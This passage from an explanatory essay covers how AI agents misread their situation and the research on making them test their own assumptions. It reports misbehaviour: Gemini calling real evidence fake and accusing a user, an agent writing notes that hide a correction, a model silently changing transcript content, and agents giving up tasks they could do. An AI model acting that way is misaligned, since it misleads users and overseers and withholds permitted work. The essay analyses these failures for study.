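According to a label in the paper, Agon itself wrote the appendix, and the history it gives conflicts with the main text on one important point. According to the main text, the videos showed objects floating and grippers closing on empty air, and a person could see at once that the robot had failed. The appendix describes videos with the same faults but attributes them to the rendering software. In that account, the robot had performed correctly, and the people spent a day wrongly convinced that the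 experiment had failed. If these were the same videos, the agents were right to accept the runs, although they may not have had a good reason.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Agon's agents mostly accepted results they should have doubted. A language model can also keep a false belief by doubting true evidence. On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince the model that the year was 2025. Its training data ended in 2024, and Karpathy had forgotten to turn on its web search.

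In a post quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, Karpathy says he kept showing Gemini 3 articles and images from 2025, and it insisted they were all fake. It accused him of making them with generative AI and cited tiny details in real pictures as "dead giveaways". Karpathy thought he might have had an early version with outdated instructions. Once he turned on the search tool, Gemini 3 accepted the date. According to an account carried by BusinessGhana, it admitted that its "internal clock was wrong" and apologized.

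Bayes' rule shows why more articles did not help. Suppose Gemini 3 assigned a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the year being 2025, and 1 in 10 to the user being a joker who would fake the evidence. If a joker would produce the same articles that exist in 2025, each article is equally likely under both explanations, so the odds stay at about 100 to 1 in favour of a joke however many articles the user provides.

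The same kind of reasoning makes it sensible to doubt a missile warning or a mislabelled data file. The mistake was the starting assumption about the date. Companies release language models months after the training data end, and people use them for a year or more, so the present is almost always later than the training data suggest. If Gemini 3 had started with a 90% probability that the year was 2025, the same articles would have raised the odds to 90 to 1 in favour of that year.

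Doubting the evidence also made the original error harder to correct. An outdated belief about the year is a small mistake that one newspaper could correct. But Gemini 3 also wrongly concluded that Karpathy was dishonest, which gave it a reason to reject anything else he might show it. Closer inspection didn't help, because any real picture contains a few odd details that can look like signs of forgery. The search tool provided evidence that Karpathy had not handled.

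A language model can answer as if the current date were earlier than the end of its training data. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested versions of OLMo 2, an open language model whose data end around 2023, on questions such as which city most recently hosted the Winter Olympics. Before fine-tuning, the answers were up to date for 4% of prompts and once correct but outdated for 81%. One possible reason is that people keep writing about an event for years, so the most recent events have the least text about them.

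### Treating the present as hypothetical

Gemini 3 still tended to treat current events as fictional when it could search the web. Three months after its release, the blogger jefftk (2026), in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, looked at the reasoning behind its answers to questions about current events. When he asked who led the US Department of War, it found news from 2026 and wrote that this "screams alternate reality or satire". It described other true search results as "almost certainly simulated" and suggested that someone was testing it. It nearly always gave a reasonable answer anyway, because it treated the search results as true within an imagined scenario.

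This worked for questions that the search results could answer, but it is a poor basis for other tasks. On Google's developer forum, raoul reported in *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future* that Gemini mistook correct 2026 dates in a log for a bug. Another user on the forum reported that a newer and smaller Gemini, 3.1 Flash-Lite, changed "Sonnet 5" to "Sonnet 3.5" when asked to tidy up speech transcripts, an error that a reader of the transcript could not have detected.

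Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* describes an attempt to find out why some language models doubt the current date. The researchers asked language models to summarize documents dated 2026, using 800 prompts, and counted how often the models expressed doubt that it was 2026. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro both did so. The researchers then took a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had not yet learned to act as an assistant and trained it on 10,000 prompts with example responses. The doubt appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the responses, but largely did not when other companies' models had written them.

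The habit therefore came mostly from the example responses, not simply from the age of the training data. About 7% of the prompts had responses that mentioned a date. Removing those prompts had almost no effect, but keeping them and replacing Gemini's responses with another language model's eliminated the habit. The training evidently had to include examples of a better way to handle dates. The experiments did not cover Gemini 4, so they don't show whether Google has since fixed the problem.

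Other companies' systems have made similar mistakes. On 3 January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity suggested that such claims probably came from misinformation. But when researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, it searched the web and answered correctly. Their CJR article, *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), attributes the failure to inconsistent decisions about when to search.

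*The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* reports that Claude did better than ChatGPT in Wired's test. Like ChatGPT, Claude first said that the event had not happened, but it added that this was only as of January 2025, when its knowledge ended. It then treated the question as a reason to check its information, searched for news, and corrected itself.

### An agent that blamed an adversary

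The longest record of an agent with a false model of its situation comes from AI Village, a public project in which agents from several companies work for months with their own computers and a shared chat. By June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had spent weeks convinced that a hostile adversary was sabotaging its computer. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), a summary written by a language model, describes how the agent kept this belief despite contrary evidence by treating both failed and successful actions as confirmation. When a web search worked normally, for example, the agent concluded that it had found a way around the adversary's keyword filter.

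On 22 June, the organizers asked the other agents to help. Several told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it might be wrong and urged it not to dismantle its firewall. Claude Opus 4.6 pointed out that the "blocked" connections were normal firewall behaviour. The agents suggested simple tests that should have failed under a network blockade, such as fetching a web page and simulating a software installation. Both worked, and Gemini 2.5 Pro withdrew its theory, though social pressure may have contributed, since about a dozen other agents were telling it that it was wrong.

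AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that the whole correction took nine minutes and was still in the agent's memory a week later. The agent went back to working on its assigned goals but was no better at them. It now blamed its difficulties on bugs, though most came from clicking in the wrong place.

Kozobarich and Horwitz describe in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* how the project's director told the agents that most of the bugs they reported were their own mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro noted that this had invalidated its whole framework, yet about six months later it developed its theory of an adversary. Gemini 3 Pro sensibly asked for a human to try to reproduce the bugs. When the human could not, Gemini 3 Pro recorded in its memory that it had disproved the bugs itself. It left out the director's correction, so its notes no longer showed that it had been wrong.

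Kozobarich and Horwitz also saw other agents, including Claude agents, adopt the Gemini agents' belief that the environment was broken and stop attempting tasks they could have done. Several agents reporting the same bug can look like independent confirmation, even if they all got the idea from one agent.

Even when an agent diagnosed its problem correctly, it did not always act. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* quotes a message in which the agent recognized that it was in a loop and wrote, "The only way out is to act, not talk," but then added, "I will wait."

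### How often agents misread their situation

People publish cases like these because they are strange or funny, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common such errors are. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1,427 hours in AI Village come from a single agent whose memory carried its mistakes from one day to the next, so the hours can't be counted as independent trials.

Less dramatic errors may go unreported. jefftk found most of Gemini's doubts only by opening its reasoning, since the answers were usually fine. Someone who read only the answers would have counted almost no failures. The displayed reasoning may also be incomplete. Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a separate language model rewrites it for viewers.

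The 800 prompts in Google DeepMind's test make it possible to calculate a rate, but every prompt involved a document from 2026, which is what triggers doubt about the date. The rate applies only to such documents, and it counts expressions of doubt whether or not the summary was wrong. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post ran a quick comparison and found that Google's open Gemma models disbelieved the date not much more often than Alibaba's Qwen. Gemini may therefore be known for this error partly because many people have looked for it in Gemini models.

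## Ways of making agents test their own model

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up its theory of an adversary within nine minutes, after other agents suggested tests that could prove it wrong. Researchers have tried to make such testing routine, so that it doesn't depend on someone suggesting it. Most leave the language model unchanged and build software around it that runs checks or controls what goes into its notes. Others train the model itself, rewarding it for noticing that a question or task is faulty.

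### Suggesting a fault and confirming it

Gelman and Shalizi doubted that a program without human-like judgment could tell whether real and simulated data differ in an important way. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) divides this task between a language model, which suggests what might be wrong with a statistical model, and an ordinary predictive check, which determines whether the suggestion is right.

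The language model reads the fitted model's code and a description of the data, but not the data themselves. It then writes a set of test statistics, often 24, as short Python functions. The software runs a predictive check with each statistic and keeps only those that reveal a significant difference between the fitted model's predictions and the data.

The software also adjusts for the number of statistics tried. If 24 independent statistics each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one would reject a sound model 71% of the time. The usual correction multiplies each p-value by 24, so the original p-value has to be below about 0.002, instead of 0.05, to reject the model. This addresses Kruschke's complaint that an analyst can keep inventing statistics until the model fails on one, as long as the software counts every attempt.

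In one trial, simulated radon levels in houses depended on uranium and on whether the measurement was taken in the basement or on the first floor. The fitted model left out the floor, and the data included two irrelevant columns, county and soil. When a language model wrote criticisms directly from the data and predictions, the resulting revisions often added every column. CriticAL produced twenty criticisms, and five passed the significance test. Four of these correctly identified the missing floor variable. The fifth was that the fitted model got the range of radon levels wrong, which was true but did not indicate the cause.

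On simulated data with known faults, CriticAL's false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen threshold, and it found more faults than a fixed check of the mean and variance. On real data, a language model used CriticAL's criticisms to revise models written by experts, and the best revision clearly beat the original on 82% of the data sets. This comparison favors the revisions, because it sets the best of several against a single original. Revisions guided by CriticAL were clearly better than those guided by a critic that saw only the model's code on 53% of the data sets, and clearly worse on 29%.

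Other systems have since used CriticAL as a component. *auto-psych* (2026), which automates the development of psychological theories, uses it to look for faults in the current best theory. The instructions require the language model to commit to its test statistics before running any.

In *Calibration, Not Compilation*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried a similar set of checks on 200 faulty statistical programs that all ran without errors. Ordinary software tests, which check that a program runs and returns output in the right form, found none of the faults. Statistical checks found 62%, or 78% when the software also fitted a few standard models for comparison. Both versions wrongly flagged 2% of correct programs.

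They then asked language models to repair faults that nobody could see from the code alone. GPT-5.1 succeeded in 33% of attempts when told only that the program might be wrong, and in 92% when given the results of the statistical checks. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 75% and 100%, but it succeeded in only 25% of attempts after learning that the program had passed all the ordinary tests. False assurances had a similar effect in Liu and Gao's code audits. Each percentage comes from only 12 attempts, though the pooled results for all the models show the same pattern.

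### A record that the agent cannot erase

In AI Village, nothing stopped Gemini 3 Pro from leaving a correction out of its notes. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, under which an agent can add to its record but not delete from it.

The agent registers each hypothesis with a probability and an observation that would test it. After a test, it attaches the result and states a new probability. The software accepts a change based on a computation only if the agent certifies that the set-up was adequate and the result valid. The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 80% or more, and as refuted only at 20% or less. If the agent can't test a hypothesis any further, it has to shelve the hypothesis and give a reason.

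In the trial, GPT-5.5 investigated why a program that simulates the forces between atoms favours certain crystal structures. In one task, the agent gave a textbook explanation a 50% chance of being right, then lowered this to 14% after running tests. It gave a refined version a 58% chance, later lowered that to 18%, and then looked for a different explanation.

Takahara and Mizoguchi compared this agent with one that had the same language model and computing tools but only made and revised plans. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The agent with the protocol followed new evidence with an update 78% of the time. Much of this difference comes from the design, because only that agent had a tool for recording beliefs and the researchers counted its use as an update. They did not compare the accuracy of the two agents' conclusions.

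The trial gives no example of the protocol overturning a confident mistake, because every hypothesis that started above 70% confidence ended up as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may not have tested its favourites severely enough. Hypotheses that it made by merging earlier ones started at 81% on average, which was already enough for a "supported" verdict. The agent also certified its own evidence, so a flaw in the set-up that it didn't notice would have gone uncaught.

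The protocol also needs a capable language model. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran computations, but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses.

### Rules that can fail

A probability attached to a vague hypothesis can survive almost any result. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, make an agent express its beliefs about its surroundings as rules with three parts:

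condition + action → result

The agent predicts the result of each action before taking it. When a prediction fails, or when something it doesn't know would affect its next decision, it proposes one or more testable rules, such as "if the agent is holding an object and standing at the open fridge, the 'cool' command makes the object cool." Before an experiment, it decides which results would support a rule and which would count against it. If the rule's condition did not hold during the experiment, the result counts neither for nor against the rule.

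An agent can act on a rule only after the rule has enough support from separate episodes, objects and tests. The event that suggested the rule is never enough alone. Later counterexamples can narrow, suspend or retire the rule.

In the most relevant trial, an agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 had to unlock a door and reach a box in the next room 40 times in a row. Only one of three keys worked, and the working key changed without notice after the twentieth attempt. The table shows success before and after the change for three agents: EvoBelief, one that remembered past events and updated its knowledge from failed predictions, and one that learned no rules.

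| Version of the task | No learned rules | Memory of events | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box lifts only with the door shut and hands empty | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% | 62%, then 95% |
| Door needs a second, empty-handed push | 2%, then 0% | 7%, then 17% | 78%, then 82% |
| Less unusual rules | 48%, then 50% | 20%, then 27% | 83%, then 78% |

The large gaps in the first two rows show mainly that EvoBelief learned the odd rules. Its success rate recovered after the switch, which is evidence that it coped with the change. When the old key stopped working, the counterexamples led the agent to drop its rule about that key, and it went back to experimenting until it had support for a new one. Those two rows used random seeds from the system's development, but on new seeds EvoBelief still succeeded in about 70% of attempts, compared with 1% for the agent without learned rules. Without deliberate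 experiments, the crucial rules never gained enough support and the advantage disappeared.

These were text worlds in which the agent could observe the result of each action and a failed experiment wasted only time. Wang, Yuan and colleagues note that real experiments can be costly or irreversible, and that an environment with random effects would require statistical tests instead of counts. EvoBelief would probably not help Ba's pessimistic investor, because nothing would prompt the investor to propose a new rule.

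### Discovery or faulty measurement

A failed prediction may also come from a broken instrument or bad data, as with the gene data that Zhang and Li altered so that rhodopsin seemed to belong to the wrong cells. *TRIAGE-PIEVO* (Li, Pu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for scientific search, distinguishes between using a surprising result as a hint about where to look next and using it as a reason to change a principle that the agent will use from then on.

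A false change of principle distorts how the agent interprets everything afterwards, whereas a missed discovery usually just delays progress. If a false change is 19 times as costly as a missed one, the agent should revise a principle only when it is more than 95% sure that the new effect is real. It can't calculate that probability from the size of the surprise, because a fault and a discovery can produce the same number. The system therefore requires three checks:

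1. Repeat the measurement in the same way. If the result holds, it can influence the search.
2. Measure the same thing through a different channel. If the two agree, the agent can adopt a new principle provisionally.
3. Test the principle on new cases, using an independent evaluator. Only this can make the principle accepted, and a single contradiction withdraws it along with everything derived from it.

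Li, Pu and colleagues say that anomalies steer the search immediately, but in their detailed procedure even this use doesn't start until the first check.

When the researchers planted false evidence, versions without the checks accepted all of it and the full system accepted none. It also found every real effect they had planted, but those effects were large. On more ordinary tasks, the full system recognized 92.4% of the real effects and had a false-revision rate of 4.8%. That rate rose to 34.5% without the test on new cases, and to 45.8% when a repeat from the same source counted as independent evidence. Counting repeats as independent would also have made the Soviet system's 29 checks look far stronger than they were.

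The checks can also make an agent's solutions worse. In a short trial, adding them to an earlier agent lowered the average quality of its best solutions from 64.8% to 60.6% of a reference value. With both the checks and a wider search for candidates, quality rose to 66.0%.

In *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw a related distinction between making a new plan with the same model and revising the model. They reserve revision for systematic prediction failures that replanning cannot resolve. In Wang, Wen and colleagues' failed runs, the agents often made a new plan without revising their model.

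### Training the habit of noticing

Software around a language model can make it run a check, but the model still has to identify what might be wrong. Training can weaken that ability. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that a standard method of rewarding good answers could cut refusals to answer unanswerable questions by more than 80%. Including 10% unanswerable mathematics problems in the training largely restored the refusals, and the improvement carried over to factual questions.

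Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, reward more than refusal. They removed or altered a necessary fact in each of many mathematics and logic problems, then scored the responses:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Asks for the missing fact | 1 |
| Gives a formula containing the unknown quantity | 0.6 |
| Declines to answer | 0.3 |
| Answers with a stated assumption | −0.3 |
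| Silently invents the missing fact | −1 |

On 274 new problems of this kind, the language model Qwen3-8B scored 22.8 before this training, 8.7 after training only on answerable problems, and 51.7 after training with these rewards. On two collections of unanswerable problems from other researchers, it scored 51.5 and 46.9 after training with the rewards, compared with 8.8 and 9.4 after answer-only training. Its accuracy on school mathematics was slightly lower, at 91.5% instead of 93.9%. A simpler method that rewarded "I don't know" reached 48.7 on the new problems, so most of the gain probably came from simply including unanswerable problems in the training.

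This is transfer between similar tasks, because in each case a careful reader can find the fault in the question. *Judge Before Answer* (2025) extends the approach to 13 subtypes of questions with false premises about images. But an agent often has to act before it can discover that its model is wrong.

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed solutions to tasks where agents might find them. On one set of computing tasks, agents came across the solutions in about 80% of runs but used them in only 37–50%. On another, in over 90% of attempts, agents read that a command would return the complete solution, but they used it in under 7%. Some agents may have ignored the solutions because using them looked like cheating, rather than from a lack of curiosity. Engländer and colleagues also found that the set-ups in which agents used such discoveries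 most did best on the original tasks, which had no planted solutions. Even with the best set-ups, agents in most trials ignored the solutions they found.

Several groups have tested whether agents recognize impossible tasks. According to *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), agents that fail to recognize an impossible task use two to five times as many tokens (the units of text they process) as agents that stop early. In *HERA*, Luo, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the agent's software instead of its language model. They took tasks that an agent could complete and changed the environment so that the same requests became impossible. After each round of failures, an automated process revised the agent's instructions, tools and control software, and created new tasks aimed at the agent's weaknesses.

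They then tested the result on 60 pairs of possible and impossible tasks, in subject areas that the practice tasks had not covered.

| Version of the agent | Stopped on impossible tasks | Completed possible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.7% | 68.3% |
| Original, with an instruction about when to stop | 68.3% | 63.3% |
| After practice | 83.3% | 76.7% |

The instruction alone made the agent stop more often on impossible tasks but complete fewer possible ones. The revised software also improved stopping with all 19 other language models that Luo and colleagues tried, by 15.3 percentage points on average. The test covered new subject areas, but the same procedure had created the impossible tasks for both practice and testing, so the results give little evidence about transfer to new kinds of fault.

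Learning to stop may not help an agent whose task can still be done another way. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) changed environments so that a successful strategy no longer worked but the task was still solvable. Agents did much worse, and their trajectories suggest that they often saw evidence of the change but did not work out its cause.

### What to do after an alarm

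An agent that suspects its model is wrong can look for independent evidence, ask for help or switch to a safer course of action. Benjamin Plaut of the University of California, Berkeley, studies the last two. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, he argues that agents will inevitably meet conditions unlike their training, and that their training data sometimes doesn't determine what they should do. For example, a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty counter can't tell from its training whether it is allowed to break a vase that is now in its way.

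Plaut and colleagues tested asking for help in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go there. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent skilfully jumped past it and continued to the right. They then let the agent hand over control to an expert for the rest of a level, and compared rules for deciding when it should do this.

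Two simple rules for asking for help did best. Under one, the agent asked when it gave no action a high probability. Under the other, it asked at random, with the same chance at every step. Asking at random worked because a long attempt was a sign of failure and going to the wrong place did no harm. An ensemble and other established detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Plaut suspects that moving one small object is a subtler change than those detectors are usually used to find.

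Plaut and colleagues tested a simple fallback for language models, permission to quit. They ran twelve models on 144 simulated tasks with tools such as web browsers, and a language model rated the results for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Instructions that listed when to quit, such as when the agent could not rule out harm, raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Just mentioning that the agent could quit raised safety by 0.17. They did not test instructions that stressed safety without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not have caused the whole gain.

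Timing matters as well. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that carried out irreversible actions and only then claimed to refuse the task.

Suppose one of two actions leads to a good outcome forever and the other to a bad one forever. An agent can't safely learn which is which by trial and error, because it can't undo a wrong choice. If a mentor is available, the agent can learn by ordinary methods in familiar situations and ask for help in unfamiliar ones. Plaut and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the average amount by which such an agent does worse than the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both fall towards zero.

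Without a mentor, the agent can choose between acting as it learned to and a fallback that always earns zero. It can then explore situations slightly outside its experience, where mistakes should be small if rewards change gradually as conditions become less familiar. It has to explore a little, because it can't learn what acting would have earned if it always chooses the fallback.

Both proofs assume that the agent can measure exactly how unfamiliar a situation is, but an agent with a wrong model may not be able to. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, had an explanation for everything that happened to it, so its situation may not have seemed unfamiliar. A safe fallback must also exist. Stopping is usually safe for an agent that books flights, but a one-legged robot would fall if it stopped in mid-hop.

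### How many alarms are real

Even a good detector will mostly raise false alarms if wrong models are rare. Suppose that 1 task in 1,000 rests on a wrong model, and that a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 2% of sound tasks. In 100,000 tasks, we would expect:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong model | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound model | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

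Only 90 of the 2,088 alarms are real, so a person who answered every alarm would find one real fault for about every 23 interruptions. That person might soon stop paying attention, since the supposed AI system in Tao's experiment lost its influence after one visible failure.

The same false-alarm rate matters much less where faults are common. When Xu, Zeng and colleagues had language models write statistical programs from scratch, between 15% and 47% of those that ran were statistically wrong. Even at 15%, if a detector caught 78% of the faults and flagged 2% of sound programs, about 87% of its alarms would be correct. Tests such as HERA's, in which half the tasks are impossible, can therefore make a detector look far more useful than it would be in ordinary work.

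Whether a 4% chance of a real fault justifies a response depends on how much is lost by responding. If a one-minute check at each alarm would reveal and prevent any real fault, the checks save time overall when a fault would waste more than about 23 minutes of work. Abandoning the task at every alarm would be worthwhile only if a fault did more than about 23 times as much harm as abandoning the task.

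An agent can improve these odds by running a second check after each alarm, before alerting anyone. If the second check has the same error rates as the first but fails independently of it, about 81 real faults and 40 false alarms remain, so about two in three of the remaining alarms are real. However, the two checks together miss 19 of the 100 faults, up from 10 with the first check alone. If the second check misses the same faults and raises the same false alarms as the first, adding it changes almost nothing.

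Triage-PiEvo relies on this kind of sequence. By default, it treats a result as an anomaly if it is more than 0.85 standard deviations from the prediction. If the prediction errors follow a normal distribution with the expected standard deviation, about 40% of ordinary results will exceed that limit. The first response to an anomaly is only to repeat the measurement. Such a sensitive limit would be useless if every anomaly changed a principle or called in a person.
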